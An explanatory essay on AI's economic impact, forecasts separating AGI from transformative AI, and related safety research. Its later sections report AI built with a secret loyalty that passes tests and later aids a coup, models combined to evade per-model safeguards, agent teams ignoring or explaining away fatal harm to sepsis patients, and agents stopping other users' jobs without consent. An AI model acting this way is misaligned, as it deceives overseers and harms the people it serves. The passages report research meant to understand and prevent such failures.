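In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. That is already more than was spent in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

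Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would differ if this spending had kept to its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the estimated increase in GDP to 0.6%.

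Carollo and colleagues put the imported share at about half, which would make the direct effect larger. Either way, the effect could reverse. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. People would still have the same AI, so neither the boom nor its end would be strong evidence of what AI can do.

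The effect of using AI is much harder to find. Carollo and colleagues think it has been small so far, and that the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman roughly agrees. In an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he said output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total. That is about a thirtieth of the growth over the period.

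Furman thinks output per hour may grow by about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, but not by the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The faster rate would cut the time output per hour takes to double from 47 years to 28. That would make people much richer over a generation, but America's output per hour grew about as fast in 1996–2001, with help from computers, and that was not another industrial revolution.

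Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and so far have lower output per hour as a result. Most have hardly used it. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. Furman expects the others to catch up, even if the models stop improving, because firms use only a small part of what AI can already do. He may be too optimistic if the successful 10% do the kinds of work that suit AI best.

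Economists still disagree about whether productivity gains from AI have started to appear. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that total factor productivity had not driven the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and that his 2026 figure for it was negative. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of gains from AI in the data available by March 2026, which statisticians had revised sharply upwards.

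Soto and colleagues found that output per hour had grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in those least exposed, such as construction. But it was already growing faster in the more exposed industries, and the gap has stayed roughly the same. Experiments find that AI speeds up particular tasks, but a firm may gain little from faster programmers if deciding what they should build takes as long as before.

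Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that executives at American firms perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, perhaps because the gains don't yet show in their accounts. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and extra demand, not from cutting costs. If so, looking only at layoffs would miss much of AI's effect.

### Restrictions on general models

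In June 2026, the American government showed that it could take a general model off the market. An executive order that month requested voluntary government access to developers' best models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

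OpenAI also restricted its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. It slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own rules. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fried reports that a limited group of organisations got Astra first and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

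These restrictions explain very little of AI's modest effect on the economy. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, and most of Astra's customers waited only a little longer than the first group. Most firms used the models they already had so little that a short delay in getting a better one can hardly have mattered. The June order may still have had an indirect effect, because a hospital or bank that saw a supplier's best models disappear overnight would have a reason not to depend on them.

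Future restrictions could matter much more. If the government had kept Anthropic's models off the market for years, the company could have kept using them internally, as in the hypothetical case of the restricted AGI. Developers might also hold back a model for their own reasons. OpenAI said in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, so it might build such a system and decide not to release it.

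Some local governments have restricted data centres rather than AI models, because of the electricity and water the centres use. Some data centres run on gas turbines, and suppliers now take more than five years to deliver certain types, up from two. These limits would keep AI expensive even for firms that are free to use it.

Rules that reserve tasks for people apply however capable the AI becomes. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. An Illinois law from the same year bars AI from providing therapy, though therapists may use it for administrative work.

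Such laws cover a tiny share of all work. But in the task model of the economy, a task reserved for people by law limits output just as much as a task that machines can't do. With an elasticity of one half, even if an AGI could do everything, a law that reserved 20% of tasks for people would cap output at 5 times its present level if workers stayed in their current tasks, or 25 times if they all moved into the reserved ones. Reserving 1% would raise the cap to at least 100 times. Reserving a few sensitive decisions would therefore do little to prevent a transformation, but reserving whole professions might prevent one.

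### Has general AI arrived without transforming society?

This record could mean that general AI has already arrived and that slow adoption and the other obstacles are holding back its effects. It could also mean that general AI hasn't arrived and that the economy is responding about as much as we'd expect to AI that can do only some of people's work. Which interpretation is right matters most if "general AI" means AI that could do most paid mental work, since chatbots have met the weakest definitions of AGI for years.

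OpenAI comes closest to a natural experiment on these obstacles, because nearly everyone there uses agents, the company can afford to run them, and staff can work with models that the public doesn't have. In August, OpenAI estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. If cost, adoption and restricted access were the only obstacles, agents should be doing nearly all the research there by now. But in October they still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

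This is good evidence that general AI in the demanding sense hasn't arrived. The number of researchers OpenAI employs is weaker evidence, because a company whose agents made each researcher far more productive might well want to hire more researchers. OpenAI is also still learning to use its agents, and has been using them heavily for only months.

Other firms' experience partly supports the first interpretation. Many of them hardly use tools that people at OpenAI use every week, so existing AI could have a much larger effect without improving. This is compatible with the evidence from inside OpenAI, because AI could currently do far more work than it does and still be unable to do most of the work that people do.

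Better data could show how large each part is. One useful measure would take the tasks that AI can do to an employer's standard for less than a person's wage, and count the share that people still do. If AI could do 60% of an insurer's work on those terms and was doing 5%, slow adoption would be the main problem. If it could do only 8%, better adoption would achieve little until the models improved. Tests like the Remote Labor Index could supply part of this measure if they also recorded costs and covered ordinary jobs.

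New firms would also provide evidence, since they have no old procedures to replace. If general AI exists, a new insurer should be able to take customers from its rivals and grow very large with only a few employees. Without general AI, it will have to hire people as it grows. Regulation and customer loyalty could slow its growth in either case, so software and design firms might provide an earlier test.

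Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI. Such a gap would be evidence of AI's economic impact, but it couldn't show by itself whether the AI was general, because a good collection of specialised tools might produce the same gap.

**Mismeasured output.** Both interpretations assume that AI's effects have been modest, but the statistics may understate them. Suppose an accountant uses AI to prepare twice as many tax returns and charges half as much for each. Her revenue is unchanged, so unless statisticians notice the lower price, they'll record no increase in output. In *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Spence warns that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

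Errors like this could hide a substantial gain, but probably not a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A change that large would probably alter employment, wages and what people can buy, even if much of it didn't show up in GDP. So far, effects on jobs are mostly limited to particular groups, such as young people in exposed occupations. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite found that their employment fell 16% relative to other workers.

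Productivity figures also provide very little evidence about the newest models. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out months after Carollo and colleagues had done most of their analysis. Even if one of these models were an AGI, firms would barely have had time to try it. The hidden investment behind the J-curve could then make measured productivity fall before it rose.

The lag before gains appear makes the first interpretation hard to refute, because its supporters can always reply that the gains are still to come. They could make it testable by saying in advance how long they expect the lag to last and which firms should benefit first. Success rates on real work are available much sooner, since an evaluator can test a model within weeks of its release. For a system as new as Astra, these rates are better evidence of whether general AI has arrived than anything in the national accounts.

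## Forecasting the two milestones separately

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. When that period ends in 2036, people may disagree about whether he was right, because an AGI that few firms had adopted could pass his jobs test without meeting his rough definition.

Forecasts of advanced AI often reach the public as a date without a clearly defined event, and the choice of event can change the date by decades.

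### Every task and every job

The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each milestone, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

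| Year of survey | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the researchers expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task, and the gap was even longer in the earlier surveys. Such a long gap is surprising because a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

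Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the jobs question requiring deployment as well as ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have pictured adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to differences in how they asked the two questions. Before estimating when all jobs could be automated, respondents had to give estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon will probably be more cautious about "every job" than someone considering "every task" in the abstract.

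The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave some people a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. For machines that can do every task, the forecast was a 50% chance within 17 years with the first format and within 34 years with the second.

The survey also contains a rarely quoted forecast of the lag between ability and impact. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would be dramatically faster two years later, and an 80% chance thirty years later. A straight line between those answers reaches 50% after about 16 years, which, counted from 2047, would be the early 2060s. This estimate is rough, because medians don't add up neatly and faster technological progress is only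 one part of transformation. But the respondents evidently didn't expect the two milestones to arrive together.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The surveyed researchers listed solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) among the few tasks that AI would probably not manage within ten years, but OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

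### One panel, two milestones

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey in which the same people answered questions about both milestones. The respondents, surveyed in April and May 2026, were a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

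For AGI, the institute asked about a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour and still qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039.

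To measure impact, the institute used the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of Level 9 and an 11% chance of Level 10.

Levels 9 and 10 most closely match Karnofsky's rough definition, so these experts put the chance of transformation by 2040 at about 35%. They put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 20% (25% of 80%), and one more year would raise it to perhaps 22%. If the two sets of answers are consistent, the experts see at least about a 13% chance that AI will transform the world by 2040 without AGI.

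I wouldn't rely heavily on the 13-point figure, because it mixes averages with medians. The institute's standard for AGI is also very high. A system that outperformed most lawyers, accountants and programmers but not most architects would fail it, yet could still change the world enormously. Some of the 13 points therefore probably reflect worlds with something close to AGI, not worlds run by specialised tools. Even so, a reader who saw only the 2050 date would wrongly think these experts expected little from AI before mid-century.

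### What economists expect from very capable AI

Cunningham was responding to a survey by the same institute and economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago when he argued that many economists don't take AGI literally. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030.

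| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

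The scenarios described what AI could do, not how many people used it, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. An AGI that charges $2,000 an hour for bookkeeping wouldn't count, so the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are close to forecasts of growth if affordable AGI arrives in 2030.

| Group | Yearly US growth in 2045–49, all things considered | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
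|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The economists' forecasts for the moderate scenario fall between their two figures. Cunningham puts the difference between the rapid and slow scenarios at about 1.5 percentage points a year.

At 3.5% a year, an economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28. Karger and colleagues calculate that this growth would make the American economy 25% bigger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, notes that the country last had a decade of growth above that rate in 1992–2001. The median economist therefore expected that if AI outperformed people at most things by 2030, the economy twenty years later would grow about as fast as it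 did in the 1990s.

The economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as their reason, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any rich country could keep up double-digit growth, since none has.

Cunningham finds the forecast hard to believe. He thinks the rapid scenario is close to AGI as he defines it, and points out that it describes 2030, which leaves two more decades for AI to improve. But the scenario covers only "most" tasks, so a few bottlenecks could remain.

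The economists were far from certain. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the experts' long-run disagreement than differing views of how fast AI would improve. Cunningham had thought the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, settling the date of AGI would leave most of the economists' disagreement unresolved.

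The 69 economists were a small, self-selected group. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 came from the list of famous economists. The researchers weighted the answers for differences in experience and location, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

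### The question on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus has had a question about AGI open since January 2020. Around the end of October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was June 2033. In late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its question and rules from another forecasting site. The rules count only "a single unified software system" that satisfies every item on a list of tests. For one test, the system has to reliably pass a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

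These rules require a single system to demonstrate specific abilities. If thousands of specialised services took over most work and tripled the size of the economy, the question would still be open, because no single system had passed the tests. It could also resolve when a laboratory announced a system that nobody had yet used. Passing such a test requires an AI to imitate a person, which most employers wouldn't want.

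Manifold's version gave an expected date of 2036, several years later than Metaculus's estimate. An expected date is an average, so a small chance that AGI takes until the 2080s can make it later than the median forecast.

A question about transformation would need quite different rules. Forecasters might be asked to predict when world output will first have grown by more than 10% a year for five years running. They would have to consider hospitals, power stations and voters as well as AI models, and they would not learn the result until five years after the growth began. That delay may make the question less attractive than one about AGI, but its answer is what most people want to know.

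### Patel and Erdil

Two forecasts from November 2026 are about ten years apart, but they are for different events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for "full automation".

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes two forecasts about AI capabilities. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

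Progress in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research also has clear tests of success. Developers mainly want to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, which they can measure. He also argues that a better way of training AI tends to help across many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work well for many other tasks.

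Patel doesn't think AI is general yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. He expects a narrow skill, AI research, to produce the general ability. One critic he answers, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing the right thing to measure is most of the work of building AGI. If she is right, automated research could make much faster progress on measurable goals than on others.

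In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself very far using a fixed stock of chips and data. He gives a 10–20% chance of such a runaway improvement within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives it more than 50%. According to Patel, Erdil also gives around a 20% chance of AI that outdoes any human expert before 2029.

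That last figure is the best one to compare with Patel's forecast because it concerns nearly the same milestone. The two men still disagree, mainly about how far AI can speed up its own development without more computing power. But "full automation" normally means that machines do all the work, including physical work, which would take longer even if Patel were right about expertise. Erdil expects robots in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would leave a lot of physical work to automate.

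Neither 2030 nor 2040 is a forecast of when transformation will happen. Transformation does not require full automation, since an economy could change beyond recognition while people still did a fifth of the tasks. Someone who accepts Erdil's median might therefore expect transformation around the mid-2030s, as might someone who accepts Patel's median and thinks firms would take five years to make use of the new systems.

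Kokotajlo's group also forecasts a milestone of its own, the "Automated Coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the group's dates as of August, which were slightly earlier still. The Automated Coder concerns only one occupation, so reaching it would not amount to AGI or transformative AI, though Kokotajlo thinks it would help bring about both.

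### Past forecasts of ability and of impact

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

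The panel that forecast AGI for 2050 also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians were between three and four hours. Within weeks, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes.

There is reason to move dates for AGI earlier than the surveys put them. It is less clear how to adjust dates for transformation, if at all. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters was about right in its predictions of 2025 benchmark scores but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as fairly new to the field and unusually bullish, since half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030.

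Revenue is an early sign of adoption, so the error counts a little against people who expect AI to spread slowly. But revenue is still a long way from a transformed economy. In the July talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and nothing in the record for 2025 contradicts him.

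### An example with numbers

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will exist by 2035. She gives transformation by that year a 50% chance if AGI exists by then and a 15% chance if it doesn't, since specialised systems might be enough.

chance of transformation = (60% × 50%) + (40% × 15%) = 30% + 6% = 36%

If she had treated AGI and transformation as the same thing, she would have given both a 60% chance. Instead, she gives a 30% chance to a world that has AGI but has not been transformed, and the same chance to a world with both.

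Now suppose she decides that AGI would spread quickly, and raises the 50% to 90%.

| By 2035 | If AGI brings transformation 50% of the time | If AGI brings transformation 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and transformation | 30% | 54% |
| AGI only | 30% | 6% |
| Transformation only | 6% | 6% |
| Neither | 34% | 34% |
| **Total chance of transformation** | **36%** | **60%** |

In the second case, transformation and AGI happen to be equally likely. Someone who confused the two would get the right probability but would still be wrong about what had happened 12% of the time.

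The 50% and 90% figures also determine how much news about AGI should change her forecast of transformation. Suppose she raises her chance of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 80% after seeing an impressive new model. Her chance of transformation then rises by 7 points, to 43%, with the 50% figure, and by 15 points, to 75%, with the 90% figure. Two sensible people can therefore agree about what an announcement means for AGI and still revise their forecasts of transformation by very different amounts.

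### Forecasting the lag

The 50% also depends on an unstated guess about how long transformation takes once AGI exists. AGI would have seven years to change the world by 2035 if it arrived in 2028, but only one if it arrived in 2034. The forecaster could set out her guesses like this.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance that transformation follows by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 80% |
| 2031 | 20% | 50% |
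| 2034 | 20% | 20% |

The average of the last column is still 50%. But suppose she learns that if AGI comes by 2035, it will come in 2028. Her probability of AGI by 2035 stays at 60%, but her probability of transformation rises from 36% to 54%. A forecast that gave only the probability of AGI by 2035 would not show this change.

It is therefore better to forecast the lag directly, for example as a 20% chance of transformation within one year of AGI, 50% within four and 80% within seven. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey would have found those lags short, as presumably would Narayanan, while Cunningham might find them long. With explicit forecasts, people can debate how quickly hospitals and power stations could change instead of what "AGI" means.

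The 15% chance of transformation without AGI needs the same care, because forecasters who think mainly about AGI are likely to leave it out. In the example, leaving it out lowers the total chance of transformation only from 36% to 30%, but the error is much bigger for someone who doubts that AGI is near. If the chance of AGI by 2035 were 20%, worlds with AGI would contribute 10 percentage points to the total and worlds without it 12, so more than half of the chance of transformation would come from routes that need no general agent. Karnofsky was in roughly this position in 2016, when he counted several such routes towards his 10%.

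Each number depends on different evidence. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index mostly concern the chance of AGI. Data on costs, adoption and regulation concern the lag, and drug trials or new materials from specialised systems concern the routes to transformative AI without AGI. A forecaster who keeps the three numbers separate can update one without changing the others. She also has to say which definition of AGI she is using. Under the expert panel's demanding standard, the 60% would probably be too high and the 15% too low, because some systems that many people would call AGI would count as routes without it.

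## Safety work if transformation comes first, and if general agents come first

The order of the two milestones affects safety work as well as forecasts, because whichever arrives first will change who holds power, what tools people have and how much they know about AI by the time the other arrives. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, makes this argument in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) using three imagined paths.

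On the path Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough makes it improve very rapidly. Superintelligent agents, possibly beyond anyone's control, then appear in a world whose governments and laws are much like today's. Forethought thinks it is especially important here to prepare AI to do safety research, and perhaps worthwhile to prepare a coordinated slowdown to allow more time. Work on most other problems can wait, because superintelligent systems could help with them if they were safe.

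In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on increasingly long tasks in many industries, and research speeds up but still needs people. Firms learn by trial and error to manage agents about as capable as a person. Some owners become extremely rich, many workers lose their jobs, and the intelligence explosion begins only later, perhaps under very different governments. This path favours work on the law and engineering of human-level agents, and on keeping power spread among many people.

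On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, judge what is true and make decisions together, mostly in the background through search engines and social platforms. Truthful tools might help governments understand their situation far better than they can today and make very large agreements feasible, but untruthful ones could mislead millions of people at once. Useful work includes measuring which tools are trustworthy, encouraging people to adopt those tools, and planning for kinds of cooperation that today's institutions couldn't manage.

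The silent path is the only one where general agents clearly come first. The turbocharged economy starts with transformation, but human-level agents appear along the way, so people would face both sets of problems at once. The epistemic path might never count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Forethought compares its eventual effects to those of literacy, computers or liberal democracy, and computers didn't cause a change as large as the industrial revolution.

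Forethought also suggests that people could change the order. It considers the silent path unusually dangerous, so it favours speeding up other uses of AI that would help people prepare, such as tools for coordination. One difficulty is that many new services now run on general models, and a model that is better at forecasting or negotiation will often be better at AI research too. But funders could help governments adopt such tools sooner without making the underlying models stronger.

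### Misuse, seizures of power and loss of work

A program doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous. One that could only find weaknesses in software would be very useful to criminals. Making each system safe separately may not be enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people can combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that none of them does reliably alone. Each provider might see only a harmless-looking part of the job, so AI companies may need to share information about suspicious customers, as banks do about fraud.

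AI could also help a few people seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace people with AI that is loyal only to that leader. Someone could build AI with a secret loyalty, so that it passes its tests and later helps with a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into military systems.

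AI with an open or secret loyalty becomes a threat once armies or governments use it, whereas exclusive access to AI could be a threat as soon as the AI exists. Exclusive access is therefore most dangerous if general agents come first. Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts, but drones and surveillance programs without general ability could also reduce the number of people a ruler depends on, and coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Governments can lower the risk by buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring it to obey the law, and ensuring that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

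Mass unemployment could do great harm even if no one misuses AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain of events in which capable AI spreads widely, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner wants, so better-behaved AI wouldn't prevent this. Most remedies would have to come from society, through taxes, benefits and decisions about where to use AI.

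### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if they kept their incomes and no AI ever disobeyed. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: these systems can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, but AI could remove that need.

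States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens' wishes. AI could have a similar effect. In the worked example of Restrepo's model, workers' share of income falls from half to 1%. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, a general strike would threaten half its revenue at first and only 1% later.

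Problems in one area can spread to others. For example, companies enriched by AI could lobby against limits on it. If the government taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say. In the severe one, AI outcompetes people for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires a sudden advance in AI or a single general agent.

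Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and change course, perhaps through serious conflict, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists. American politics in 2026 partly supports this view. By September data centres were unpopular, and legislators were begging to stay in session to act on AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

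Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome much of the resistance, because firms and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. This argument is strongest where AI has a large advantage and rivals are closely matched. For example, a country could probably keep human judges without falling far behind, but it might find keeping human fighter pilots too risky.

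People also have to notice the change before they can resist it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may have more control over her work than before. Researchers might have to interview people like her to find out who is making the decisions.

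Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting what AI may decide or own, making democratic processes faster and more representative, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Teams of agents that do worse than one

AI systems that behave well individually can also cause harm when they interact. Developers mostly test alignment, meaning whether a system does what people want, one agent at a time. Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

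In one experiment, agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missing a case was fatal. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient.

The researchers had made it impossible to both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep to the budget, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half of the cases.

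The study compared one agent doing the whole job with a project manager dividing it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 points for two less capable models.

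Another task was to build a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. These differences explained the recommender results much less well.

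Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the single agent's level. A similar remedy worked best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically doubtful clients.

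Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choices as the standard. That standard is reasonable when a missed case kills someone, but it would be a poor one if the single agent also made bad choices.

### When every user has an agent

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In a transformed economy, many agents would work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for all users with separate agents for each user, in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

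| What the users shared | What the score measured | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for running AI jobs | Value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code to a project before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the patients they displaced rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

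In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. A single agent serving everyone met a user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

As the groups sharing the AI budget grew from 4 to 16 users, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of total output could reward behaviour that most users would hate. The personal assistants often placed an order too early. When they did, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had the message in view only 47–67% of the time.

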